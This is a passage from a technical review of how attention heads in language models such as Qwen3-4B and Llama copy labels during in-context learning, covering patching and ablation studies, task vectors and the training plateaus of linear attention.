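Once a label token holds both its label and the class of its sentence, the model still has to bring the right label to the position where it answers. In an early account of this step, Yu and Ananiadou proposed that in a few late heads, the output-value weights extract the label from each label token and the key-query weights determine how much each token counts. They tested Llama-7B and GPT-J with the labels foo and bar on five datasets covering financial news, news topics, product reviews, hate speech and film reviews. In each model they found 12 such heads, six for each label. As described earlier, removing the six that favour the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%.

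They also took the vector that each of these heads would pass on from a label token, projected it onto the vocabulary, and subtracted the log-probability of bar from that of foo. The resulting score is positive when the vector favours foo. The table gives average scores for prompts whose correct answer is foo.

| Heads | Attention to foo tokens | Attention to bar tokens | Score from foo tokens | Score from bar tokens |
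|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, foo heads | 0.74 | 0.05 | +0.61 | −0.57 |
| Llama, bar heads | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.66 |
| GPT-J, foo heads | 0.54 | 0.04 | +0.96 | +0.10 |
| GPT-J, bar heads | 0.22 | 0.20 | −0.25 | −1.66 |

Llama's foo heads pass on both labels about equally well, so their effect depends on where they attend. The other three groups mostly promote one label. For example, Llama's bar heads pass on almost nothing useful from a foo token. The claim that output-value weights extract the label therefore fits the 12 heads as a group better than it fits each head individually.

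Yu and Ananiadou attribute the choice between labels mainly to attention. When they swapped the labels, so that bar became correct, the attention of Llama's foo heads to bar tokens rose by 125% and their attention to foo tokens fell by 22%. But the 125% rise is from a very small base. Applying both changes to the values in the table gives about 0.58 on foo and 0.11 on bar, so these heads still attend more to foo when it is the wrong answer. Llama's bar heads do switch, from 0.37 on foo and 0.20 on bar to roughly 0.21 on foo and 0.37 on bar.

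Even that switch could be partly due to position, because the last two examples in these prompts always have the query's class. Yu and Ananiadou found that attention shifted when they reordered the examples. Removing the position-dependent part of the attention scores in the 12 heads reduced the variation in accuracy across example orders by 23% in Llama and 11% in GPT-J.

### Exchanging the labels

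Gao and Gao separate the label from its position and its sentence by swapping the two labels throughout a prompt and changing nothing else. The swap changes Qwen3-4B's margin by −7.18 nats. As explained earlier, patching the label tokens in every layer would reproduce this change in any transformer, so only narrower patches show where a trained model reads the label.

In Qwen, patching just the values at the label tokens in layers 21–29 accounts for 86% of the effect. For the eight sharpest reader heads, the values account for −2.16 nats and the keys for +0.56, which is in the wrong direction. Changing an example's sentence instead had an effect through these heads' keys and almost none through their values. Together, these experiments are good evidence that the reader heads attend according to the class and pass on the label. It isn't clear why exchanging the labels has a positive effect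 through the keys, since it should not change them at all if they held only the class.

Label information is also fairly concentrated in a few key-value groups. Layers 21–29 contain 72 such groups, each shared by four heads. Three of them carry about half of the exchange effect, and one group in layer 24 carries a quarter. Each of the three supplies keys and values to one of Qwen's sharpest readers.

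The evidence is weaker for the other models. In SmolLM3, patching keys and values together in layers 21–29 accounts for −2.94 of −5.55 nats. For Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao list only the result of patching all layers, which was guaranteed to succeed.

### Matching the query to the label tokens

Qwen has about ninety reader heads, which need information about the query's class to find matching label tokens. Two heads, one in layer 22 and one in layer 23, supply much of this information. When Gao and Gao replaced the query with a sentence of the other class, the margin changed by −1.33 nats. Patching the outputs of these two heads alone changed it by −0.53 nats, while patching random pairs of heads from the same layers changed it by less than 0.05 nats.

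What the two heads write has a cosine of only 0.07 with $u$, the class direction that the label tokens hold. The readers' key-query maps translate between the two. Gao and Gao used these maps to find the directions at the query that would raise each reader's attention to a given class. The space of those directions contains 64% of what the two heads write, compared with 4% for a random space of the same size. SmolLM3 and Llama spread this job over more heads.

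If $n$ of the $N$ label tokens match the query and score $L$, and the others score 0, the softmax gives the matching tokens a total attention of

$$m = \frac{n e^L}{n e^L + (N - n) + c}$$

where $c$ accounts for every other position in the prompt. With $L$ and $c$ fitted for each head on prompts with twelve examples, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 Qwen heads. It also predicted attention in prompts with one label token per class, with a median error of 0.07.

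The formula failed on prompts with eighteen examples, where it overestimated attention for more than 90% of heads. One reader's total attention to the matching tokens was 0.18 when there were six of them and 0.19 when there were nine. In longer prompts, extra examples mostly divide the same attention among more label tokens, so repeating a label does not by itself make a single reader copy it more strongly.

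### Why many heads take part

Gao and Gao explain the large number of heads with a bound on what one head can add to the answer directly. Suppose head $i$ gives a total attention of $m_i$ to label tokens for the correct answer. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the vectors at those tokens with the correct label and with the other one. Changing the label then changes the head's output by $m_i W_O W_V \Delta$. Let $w$ be the direction in the final residual stream that raises the correct label's score relative to the other's, and let $\rho$ be the number by which the model's final normalisation divides that stream. The head's direct effect on the margin is

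$$\frac{m_i}{\rho}\, w^\top W_O W_V \Delta \;\le\; \frac{m_i}{\rho}\, \lVert W_O W_V \Delta \rVert\, \lVert w \rVert$$

The two sides are equal only if the head writes exactly along $w$. A head can therefore be limited by weak attention, by an output-value map that shrinks the difference between labels, or by writing that difference in a direction that has little effect on the answer.

No head in Qwen directly contributes more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Changing the margin by 1.3 nats to reverse an answer needs at least four, because each head can go from +0.2 to −0.2. More heads are actually involved, with 14 accounting for half of a class reversal and 46 for 80%. In SmolLM3, eight heads account for half and 45 for 80%.

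The limit of 0.2 nats on these contributions is an observation about Qwen. It doesn't follow from the inequality, which would allow one head to write the whole answer if its weights were large enough. The inequality also applies only to what heads write directly into the answer. A reader could have a much larger effect through later layers, so the bound can't determine how many readers the model needs.

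Ablation is a more direct test. Removing any single reader lowers the margin by at most 0.09 nats, but removing twenty together lowers it by 0.74. Removing twenty random heads from the same layers has almost no effect (+0.02). Qwen's average margin on prompts with twelve examples is about 0.68 nats, so the twenty readers account for roughly all of it.

If the model uses many readers only because each one is weak, making a few stronger should compensate for losing the rest. Gao and Gao tested this with three sharp readers, one from each of the three key-value groups that carry half of the label exchange. The table shows the change in margin, in nats, for rare-word labels (such as zorp) and arbitrary ones (such as foo).

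| Intervention in Qwen3-4B | Rare words | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Double the output of the three readers | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| Double the output of three random heads | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Remove the other seventeen readers | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Remove the seventeen, multiply the three by four | −0.46 | −0.44 |

Amplifying the three heads recovers about half of the loss for rare words and very little for arbitrary labels. Multiplying their output by eight makes the answers worse. Gao and Gao conclude that the other reader heads carry information that these three lack. But amplifying a head also amplifies everything else it writes, which may disrupt later layers before the label signal is strong enough. The experiment shows that three amplified heads work less well than twenty, but it doesn't establish why.

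### From the readers to the answer

The reader heads contribute only part of the answer directly. The final residual stream is the sum of the outputs of all the model's components, so Gao and Gao could divide the margin exactly among them. In a class reversal that changed the margin by −1.33 nats, attention heads in the last six layers contributed −1.12 and those in layers 21–29 contributed −0.36. The late feed-forward layers contributed +0.25, partly offsetting the change.

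This accounting credits whichever component writes last, even if another component supplied the information. To trace the information, Gao and Gao changed the class of one example's sentence and patched the outputs of twenty readers at the answer position from the changed prompt into the original. They then repeated the patch while holding the inputs of the last six layers at their original values, to see how much of the effect passes through those layers.

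| Effect on the margin (rare words / arbitrary labels) | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt | −1.80 / −0.95 | −2.05 / −1.30 | −1.92 / −0.86 |
| Outputs of twenty readers patched | −1.08 / −0.54 | −2.16 / −1.52 | −0.86 / −0.46 |
| Same patch, late attention held | −0.81 / −0.35 | −1.38 / −1.24 | −1.02 / −0.61 |
| Same patch, late attention and feed-forward layers held | −0.39 / −0.19 | −0.79 / −0.53 | −1.09 / −0.52 |

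In Qwen, nearly 60% of the effect passes through the twenty readers. Late attention heads pick up between a quarter and a third of what the readers write, late feed-forward layers pick up 30% to 40%, and the rest reaches the answer without passing through either. Since late heads write most of the answer but depend on these twenty readers for only part of it, they must also get label information elsewhere, either from other readers or by attending directly to the label tokens.

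The role of the late feed-forward layers is less clear. They pass on part of the readers' signal in this test, but in the accounting their output opposes the change. Holding these layers fixed also strengthened the effect of the two heads that supply the query's class from −0.53 to −0.66 nats, so the layers opposed those heads too. The experiments used different prompts and changes, so the results could all be correct, but they don't support a single description of what these layers do.

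In Llama, by contrast, the readers carry about half of the effect, and holding the last six layers fixed does not reduce it. Gao and Gao infer that the readers' output reaches the answer without a late relay. However, Llama's readers are in layers 14–27 and the held layers start at 22, so the test would not have detected a relay in layers 15–21.

### Heads that oppose the most recent label

Some heads suppress a label that other heads are copying. Gao and Gao identify 24 such heads in layers 22–34 of Qwen. Removing them raises the average margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads. In Llama, removing any one such head changes the margin by at most 0.12 nats, but removing 24 together raises it by 1.90.

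These heads lower the average margin, but they also offset a bias in the readers, which score the last label token 0.5 to 0.85 nats higher than the first and so give it about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention. Without the opposing heads, Qwen favours whichever label came last. When they are present, the order of the examples makes no difference on average, although reordering still moves the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

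Earlier work found similar heads in other settings. *Copy Suppression* (2023) suggests that these heads form because early heads copy too readily. A word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, but a model that relied on this pattern alone might continue "All's fair in love and" with "love".

Late heads can also make the right answer less likely. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave models examples of an unknown arithmetic operation and made one example follow a different operation. When this turned a correct answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B used the operation from the conflicting example 81% of the time. Certain late heads had reduced their support for the correct operation. Removing a few heads, including some earlier ones that attend too much to particular positions, improved performance by more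 than 10%.

### The signal that turns reading on

Qwen copies labels reliably only if the prompt repeats some of them. Its accuracy is about 20% with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. It can still retrieve a label that appears only once if other labels repeat.

Gao and Gao trace this to a direction $g$ in the residual stream at the answer position. Sixteen heads in layers 1–9 detect repeated labels, and heads in layers 20–23 combine their results. Removing the sixteen heads roughly halves the difference along $g$ between prompts with and without repeats. The source of the remaining difference is unknown.

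The signal works by shifting attention away from the first token of the prompt. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing to copy still has to attend somewhere. The readers attend to the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. Adding $g$ to a prompt without repeats lowers three readers' scores for the sink by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to matching label tokens, but changes the difference between matching and non-matching tokens by less than 0.5 nats. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) supports the general idea by showing that heads no longer needed sinks when given a gate that depends on the current representation, while fixed gates did not remove the need.

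The readers account for only part of the signal's effect. On prompts without repeats, adding $g$ after removing the detectors left the margin 0.58 nats above its original level. When Gao and Gao kept $g$ out of the twenty readers' queries, the gain was still 0.43 nats. The signal is also weaker in Llama, which outputs a label on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% in Qwen.

### Labels that have meanings of their own

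A model can often choose between labels like "animal" and "food" without learning anything from the examples. Swapping the labels, so that sentences about animals are labeled "food", makes the examples contradict the words' usual meanings. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested this with 16 examples per class. Small models mostly kept to the usual meanings. The larger text-davinci-002 followed the swapped labels, and its accuracy, measured against the usual meanings, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%.

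Gao and Gao separate the two influences within one model. They give it the same twelve examples with natural labels and with exchanged ones, and in both cases count the answer that the examples support as correct. Write $R$ for the part of the margin that follows the examples and $P$ for the part that follows word meaning. The two parts agree when the labels are natural and conflict when they are exchanged:

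$$M_{\text{natural}} = R + P, \qquad M_{\text{exchanged}} = R - P$$

$R$ is therefore half the sum of the margins, and $P$ is half the difference. In Qwen3-4B the margins are 5.40 and 0.35 nats, which gives $R = 2.87$ and $P = 2.52$. In all three models $R$ is between 2.7 and 2.9, and $P$ is between 2.2 and 2.7. The influences nearly cancel when the labels are exchanged, so Qwen's odds for the answer that the examples support are only about 1.4 to 1, compared with more than 200 to 1 for natural labels.

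$R$ is larger than the 1.62-nat margin with arbitrary labels on the same sentences, so meaningful words make the examples themselves more effective. More heads also help to copy these words. In Qwen, the 79 heads described earlier preserve only a quarter of $R$, but after Gao and Gao added 110 more, the full set of 189 preserved nearly all of it. When the labels are arbitrary, many of the added heads attend to the label tokens in the same way but barely affect the answer. The $m_i$ in the bound above is therefore similar for both kinds of label, but these heads' output-value maps presumably turn the difference between familiar words into something more useful for the answer. Comparing $w^\top W_O W_V \Delta$ for the two kinds of label would test this directly.

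It is less clear where word meaning enters. Gao and Gao place it outside the heads that copy labels. Removing every feed-forward layer except a named group of late ones causes a drop of 3.8 nats with natural labels and 1.1 with arbitrary ones. But 3.8 is more than $P$, so the removal must also have damaged the part that follows the examples, unless word meaning began to favour the wrong label. Gao and Gao have better evidence that late attention heads suppress the effect of word meaning, since removing the unnamed late heads raises $P$ by about 2 nats in all three models.

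*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tests an extreme case with only one label to copy. Its prompts label all eight examples "cat" and then describe a dog. Six models with up to eight billion parameters preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12% of the time. In Llama-3.2-1B, Liu projected the residual stream onto the vocabulary after each layer. The projections favoured "dog" on nearly every prompt at layers 9–11, but on none by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and later layers override it. The late reversal fits the account of label copying, but every test description was of a dog, so the middle layers might favour the word "dog" whatever the description.

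Gao and Gao also compared four sizes of Qwen3 to see why larger models follow exchanged labels better. The last column is the sum of the increases in $P$ from removing the opposing heads one at a time.

| Parameters | $R$ | $P$ | Margin with exchanged labels | Word meaning held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 | 1.73 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 | 2.06 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 | 3.61 |
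| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 | 4.03 |

They stress that the opposing heads suppress more word meaning as the exchanged-label margin rises. However, larger models also have more word meaning to suppress. If the effects of single heads simply add up, word meaning would contribute $1.10 + 1.73 = 2.83$ nats in the smallest model without these heads, and they remove 61% of it. The shares in the other three models are 57%, 59% and 59%. The opposing heads therefore seem to remove about the same share of word meaning at every size, and the balance shifts because the influence of the examples grows faster than that of word meaning.

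Instruction tuning strengthens both influences but doesn't change their balance much. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, $R$ is 7.30 and $P$ is 6.75, so the margin with exchanged labels is still only 0.55 nats. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found similar behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After eight examples with exchanged sentiment labels, the model used the exchanged labels on 52.6% of film-review sentences from SST-2. Krishna Kumar takes this as a sign that examples can't redefine what a label means in models of this size. The nearly even split could also occur if examples and word meaning have opposite effects of about equal strength.

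## Head outputs that represent the task or the set of labels

The margin compares only two labels, so it can be large even when the model outputs neither. A model that scores foo far above bar may still continue the prompt with "the". To answer correctly, it has to score the correct label above the other labels, and the labels as a group above the rest of the vocabulary. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, call the first of these "task learning" and the second "task recognition".

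Write $\ell$ for the logits, the scores that the final softmax turns into probabilities, $Y$ for the set of labels and $y^*$ for the correct one. The two quantities are

$$\text{learning: } \ell(y^*) - \underset{y \in Y,\ y \ne y^*}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \ell(y) \qquad\qquad \text{recognition: } \max_{y \in Y} \ell(y) - \max_{t \notin Y} \ell(t)$$

With two labels, the first is the margin used in earlier sections. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the correct answer is foo. Head A adds 1 to the logit of foo and subtracts 1 from the logit of bar, while head B adds 4 to both logits.

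| Active heads | foo | bar | the | and | Learning | Recognition | Probability of foo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 8% |
| A | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 21% |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 46% |
| A and B | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 83% |

With head A alone, the model ranks the right label above the others but still answers "the". With head B alone, it answers with a label, but the right one only by chance. A head could also write a vector that represents the task, such as "capital of", which need not contain any label.

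### Finding heads for each role

Yang and colleagues score each head by its output $a$ at the answer position. Let $u_y$ be the unembedding vector of label $y$, and let $P$ project onto the space that the labels' vectors span:

$$\text{recognition score} = \lVert P a \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{learning score} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{y \ne y^*}\ a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_y)}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

The study adds up each head's scores over 50 prompts and takes the top 3% of heads in each ranking, about 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama3-8B. It covers six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters and seven text classification datasets, with eight examples per prompt.

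These scores match the definitions only loosely, so the interventions are better evidence than the rankings. Suppose the vectors for foo and bar are orthogonal and have length 1, and foo is correct. A head that writes 0.6 towards foo and 0.3 towards bar has a recognition score of 0.67 and a learning score of 0.45. A head that writes 0.05 towards foo and −0.05 towards bar has a learning score of 1.41, the highest possible. Yet the second head adds only 0.1 to foo's margin over bar, while the first adds 0.3. The recognition score is a length, so it also can't distinguish heads that promote all the labels from heads that suppress them.

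In Llama3-8B, removing the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were one of the prompt's labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Accuracy can't exceed that share, so it fell sharply too. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but lowered that share by only about 10%. The other models behaved similarly.

The researchers changed the prompts in two ways to test whether the roles are independent. When they scrambled the letters of the example texts, leaving nothing to learn from them, removing the learning heads had little effect. When they replaced the labels with digits, removing the heads that recognised the original labels also had little effect, but removing the learning heads still lowered accuracy.

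The result with digits is hard to reconcile with the finding that recognition heads are largely the same across tasks. In the Llama models, removing the heads selected for "positive" and "negative" also reduced accuracy to nearly zero on two datasets with the labels "true" and "false" (one also has "maybe"). Perhaps these heads handle label words in general but not digits.

### Where the heads attend

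Recognition heads attend more to the label tokens than other heads do, while learning heads attend mainly to the query. Some recognition heads may be the reader heads described by Gao and Gao, which pick out the correct label by attending to label tokens. A reader head that gives foo twice as much attention as bar would write something like the 0.6 and 0.3 in the example above, so it would rank as a recognition head even though it helps to choose the label. This overlap could explain why the two findings seem to conflict.

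The learning heads could partly reflect word meaning. When the researchers flipped the labels in the examples, removing these heads raised accuracy. They attribute this to the heads capturing the original pairing of texts and labels, which sounds more like word meaning than learning from the prompt. However, the results with scrambled texts and digits suggest that the heads do learn from the prompt, because heads that relied only on the query and the usual meanings of labels should not have depended on readable examples or helped with digits. The group probably contains both kinds of head.

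Learning heads also tend to come earlier in the model than recognition heads. In Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers, their average layers are 16.9 and 26.2 respectively. Yang and colleagues applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer and found that the correct label overtakes the other labels within a few layers, but the highest-scoring label overtakes the highest-scoring unrelated word only much later. The model can therefore rank the correct label above the others long before any label is a likely answer, as in the second row of the table. The difference in average layer may be partly an artefact of the scores. The recognition score depends on vector length, so it tends to be higher in layers that write large vectors, whereas the learning score divides the length out.

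### Vectors that induce a task

In 2023, Hendel, Geva and Globerson took the residual stream at the last token of a prompt with examples and inserted it into a prompt with only a query. The model then often performed the task shown in the examples. Todd and colleagues obtained a similar effect by summing the average outputs of selected heads, and called the sum a function vector. Both are task vectors. Dong and colleagues tested the first kind on Llama-13B with tasks that included translation, grammar and general knowledge, and it raised average accuracy on prompts without examples from 10.3% to 72.3%.

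Yang and colleagues built task vectors from their two groups of heads. In most models, vectors from recognition heads restored much more accuracy than vectors from learning heads. They attribute this to how important recognition is in classification, but averaging the heads' outputs over queries would also produce this gap, because it keeps only what is common to all queries. If a head adds $(+1, -1)$ to the scores of the two labels for a positive query and $(-1, +1)$ for a negative one, its average output is zero. When the task was to write a film review with a given sentiment, which has no fixed set of answers, vectors from learning heads usually worked better.

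*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) finds that in three Pythia models, some function-vector heads that respond to the examples' labels work against the correct answer. It also cites Yin and Steinhardt's comparison of twelve models, in which function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for learning from a few examples.

An extracted vector may not show how much a single vector can do. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) instead train a vector $\theta$, which they add to the residual stream. They keep the model's weights fixed and use gradient descent on $\theta$ to minimise $-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$ on queries with known answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent over seven datasets for Llama3.1-8B, with the vectors added at layer 16.

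| Where the vector goes | Extracted residual stream | Summed head outputs | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| last token | 37.8 | 37.3 | 83.5 |
| fourth token | 2.2 | 2.7 | 78.4 |
| last five tokens, one vector each | 18.0 | 31.9 | 86.4 |
| last token, with eight examples in the prompt | 56.1 | 74.8 | 84.6 |

With eight examples and no added vector, accuracy is slightly less than 80%. The trained vector has an advantage, however, because it is trained on many more labelled queries (240 for antonyms). Its accuracy shows what the model can do with one added vector, but not that the model forms such a vector when it reads a prompt.

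A transfer test suggests that much of the information in these vectors is about the label set. The vector for SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, gave 46.2% accuracy on the related dataset RTE and at most 1.3% on the other five datasets. SNLI and RTE share the labels "true" and "false". Guessing between two labels gives about 50%, so the vector seems to have transferred the labels but not the ability to choose between them.

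### How heads use an injected vector

The same study tested whether output-value maps account for the effect of a trained vector. If $\theta$ is added to the last token and a later head gives that token an attention weight $A$, the head's output changes by about $A\, W_O W_V\, \theta$. This ignores normalisation and any change in attention. Yang and colleagues left out the attention weights and summed over every head $h$ after the injection point:

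$$\theta_{OV} = \sum_{h} W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, \theta$$

They rescaled this sum to the length of $\theta$ and injected it at the original layer in place of $\theta$. In Llama3.1-8B, the rescaled sum recovered much of the gain in accuracy. It also worked in four of seven other models, but failed in Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-70B. They also added $\theta$ itself to the final layer to restore the part that reaches the answer directly, but leaving this out made almost no difference.

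The reconstruction shows that the maps can turn the vector into something useful, but it doesn't reproduce the model's actual computation. It gives heads that don't attend to the last token the same weight as heads that do, and it sends the result through the same heads again. A more faithful version, which added each layer's contribution at that layer, worked less well. The researchers attribute this to differences in scale between layers.

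They also tried a reconstruction from feed-forward layers, which recovered far less. The comparison is not quite fair, because they applied each layer to $\theta$ alone. A nonlinear layer may respond quite differently when $\theta$ is added to what is already in the residual stream.

Ablation gives more consistent evidence. In all eight models, removing the 10% of later heads with the largest estimated influence on the answer reduced the vector's effect far more than removing random heads. These heads are most common just after the injection layer, and they attend more to the last few tokens than random heads do. So they can use the vector without any examples in the prompt, by attending to the position that holds it and passing it through their output-value maps.

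The maps must do different things at different layers. In Llama3.1-8B, vectors trained for early layers project onto unrelated words, and the following layers turn them towards the labels. Vectors trained for late layers already point towards words related to the task.

### When one vector is enough

Dong and colleagues propose that a task vector acts like a single example made from a weighted sum of the real ones. In their linear-attention model, let $\tilde x$ be the feature part of this sum and $\tilde y$ its label part. Up to a scale factor, the prediction for a query $x$ is then

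$$\hat y = \tilde y\, (\tilde x \cdot x)$$

Every prediction lies along $\tilde y$, and the query determines only its size and sign. That is enough for two opposite classes. If $\tilde x = \mu$ and $\tilde y = q$, the query $\mu$ gives a positive multiple of $q$ and the query $-\mu$ gives a negative one. In general, three or more labels need more than one direction.

Such a vector fails on a task that reverses itself. Suppose the task is to switch the case of each letter, so that a becomes A and A becomes a. A single matrix would have to turn $x$ into $y$ and $y$ into $x$. If all its outputs lie along one direction, then $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice has to return $x$, so $c^2 = 1$ and $y = \pm x$, which means the matrix can only copy or negate $x$. The table compares this prediction with results from Llama-7B, using ten examples.

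| Task | Accuracy with the full prompt | Accuracy with a task vector |
|---|---|---|
| lower to upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| upper to lower case | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| swap the case | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| translate between English and French, in either direction | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| copy the letter | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| antonyms | 0.83 | 0.73 |

When swapping case, the model usually produced the right letter but guessed its case. Using several vectors helped a little. With four examples in the prompt, Llama-13B scored 67.2% on reversible tasks with no added vector, 70.4% with one, and 72.5% with a separate vector at every arrow.

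The formula can't be the whole explanation, because a single output direction could not produce a different capital for every country. The model must supply the capitals from what it learned in training, while the vector indicates only the relation. Bu and colleagues' proof about question-answer training covers this case. Adding a fixed direction also fails on the case-swapping task, because the direction must be added for a lower-case letter and subtracted for an upper-case one.

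A single vector could still make a nonlinear model swap the case of any letter it receives. In *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026), a single trained vector induced up to nine tasks in Llama models with no measurable loss of accuracy. The limit Dong and colleagues found may therefore apply only to extracted vectors. Training a vector on the case-swapping task would test this.

### Compressing the prompt or consulting each example

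Task vectors suggest that the model compresses its examples into one summary, which later layers can apply to any query. The reader heads of the previous section suggest that it consults the examples separately and copies the label that matches. An identity from Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, makes the difference precise. The averaged value vector of any head can be written as

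$$v = w\, v' + b$$

where $v'$ is the average that the head would compute if it could not attend to the examples, $w$ is the share of attention that stays on other tokens, and $b$ is what the head retrieves from the examples. If the model uses a summary, $b$ should be nearly the same for every query. If it looks up labels, $b$ should change with the query's class.

Xiong and colleagues find that $w$ and $b$ vary little between queries of the same task. Using the average $w$ and $b$ in prompts without examples recovers much of the benefit of examples, and generally works better than adding a fixed vector. But none of the eight tasks they test requires the model to learn arbitrary labels. Even a small part of $b$ could determine which of two labels the model predicts while the rest of $b$ stayed the same.

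The summary appears to be a sum over examples. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) extracted a function vector for each example in Gemma-2 2B by hiding the other examples from the answer position. A weighted sum of these vectors had an average cosine of at least 0.925 with the full prompt's function vector, and injecting the sum reproduced most of that vector's effect. The weights depended on an example's position but were the same for all prompts, which fits a summary better than a lookup. However, the answer position could still attend to the query, so each example's vector may already have depended on the query.

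When some examples in a prompt were ambiguous, fitting both copying and another rule, the function-vector heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. This difference grew when examples could attend to earlier examples. So even a summary of the task may depend on which examples the heads attend to.

The two mechanisms can also work in sequence. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studies abstract patterns such as ABA, in which the third item repeats the first. Adding a function vector to Gemma 2-2B raised its accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%. Removing nine later heads at the query position reduced that accuracy to 13%, so the vector supplies the rule but other heads have to carry it out. The researchers multiplied the vector by 25 before adding it, which may exaggerate its normal role.

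The case for a summary is strongest when the model already knows the relation and the answer is absent from the prompt, as when it names a country's capital, because there is no label to copy. Lookup is better supported when the labels are arbitrary, as in Gao and Gao's patching experiments. A summary is still possible there, since one vector can in principle link two opposite classes to two labels.

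One could distinguish between the accounts by taking a vector from the answer position of a prompt with arbitrary labels and adding it to prompts that contain new queries but no examples. Some of the new queries should belong to the original query's class and some to the other class.

| Content of the vector | Accuracy, same class | Accuracy, other class |
|---|---|---|
| the task, including which label goes with which class | high | high |
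| the answer to the original query | high | low |
| only the set of labels | about 50% | about 50% |

The test would need to cover every layer, because the vector might hold the task in one layer and the answer in a later one. Swapping the labels in the original prompt should reverse the answers in the first two cases. A second test could block attention from the answer position to the examples in the layers after the vector forms. The model would still answer correctly if the vector were a complete summary, but not if it had to look up information in the examples later. Both tests need arbitrary labels, because with meaningful labels a vector that contains only the label set can restore high accuracy.

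## The order in which these representations appear during training

When researchers train small transformers to learn in context, the loss often stays flat for a long time and then falls quickly. The model can change a lot while the loss is flat, because attention to the right label token and an output-value map that passes on its label each do little to lower the loss without the other. The loss alone therefore can't show which part formed first, or whether it had to form first.

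### Plateaus from weights that multiply each other

Two numbers are enough to produce a plateau. Let $w$ be how strongly a linear-attention head responds to inputs that match the query, and $m$ the weight it gives their labels. Suppose the prediction is right when $mw = 1$, with the loss $\tfrac12(1 - mw)^2$. Gradient descent with very small steps follows

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = w(1 - mw) \qquad\qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = m(1 - mw)$$

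Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so both grow slowly while they are small. If they start at the same value $s_0$, their product $p = mw$ obeys $dp/dt = 2p(1-p)$ and follows an S-shaped curve. The table uses $s_0 = 0.001$.

| Time | $m$ and $w$ | Product | Loss, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.003 | 0.994 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
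| 7 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

By time 4 the weights have grown about 55-fold, but the loss has fallen by less than 1%. The product reaches one half at about time $\ln(1/s_0)$, which is 6.9 here, and a starting value ten times smaller would delay this by 2.3. The drop in loss takes the same amount of time whatever the starting value.

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) derives this behaviour for full models trained on regression. If each head has a single merged key-query matrix, the loss has one plateau and one abrupt drop. For inputs that vary equally in all directions, the paper solves for the whole loss curve, which has the same S shape as the example.

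When the key and query weights are separate, learning is slower because the prediction contains a product of three small quantities instead of two. In the example, the common value would follow $ds/dt = s^2(1 - s^3)$ and take about 98 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with about 4 for two factors.

A head with one key vector and one query vector can also handle only one direction of the input. The model therefore learns the directions one at a time, and the loss falls in steps. In one experiment, the inputs varied along four independent directions with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model learned them in that order. With long prompts, the theory predicts plateaus at losses of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, each equal to the total variance of the directions not yet learned. The time to learn a direction scales with the inverse square of its variance, so from the same initialization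 the last direction takes 16 times as long as the first. A model stopped on one of these plateaus performs regression using only the directions it has learned.

The merged model avoids the later plateaus because one label weight multiplies the whole key-query matrix. Once that weight has grown, every entry of the matrix receives a useful gradient, even entries that are still zero. Heads in real transformers lie in between, because several key-query pairs share an output-value map. With eight input directions and four pairs per head, Zhang and colleagues saw clear plateaus only before the model learned the first and fifth directions, when a new head had to start from small weights.

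Within a head, the label weight, key and query start small and stay equal in size as they grow, so none is learned before the others. Only the input directions are learned in sequence, and the data determine those directions. The earlier two-number model, which used a hinge loss, learned its label weight first, but only because its attention started with a slight preference for matches while its label weight started at zero.

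Larger starting weights shortened every plateau, and the largest that Zhang and colleagues tried gave a smooth decline with no sudden drop. The contrast between one drop and several remained when they added a softmax.

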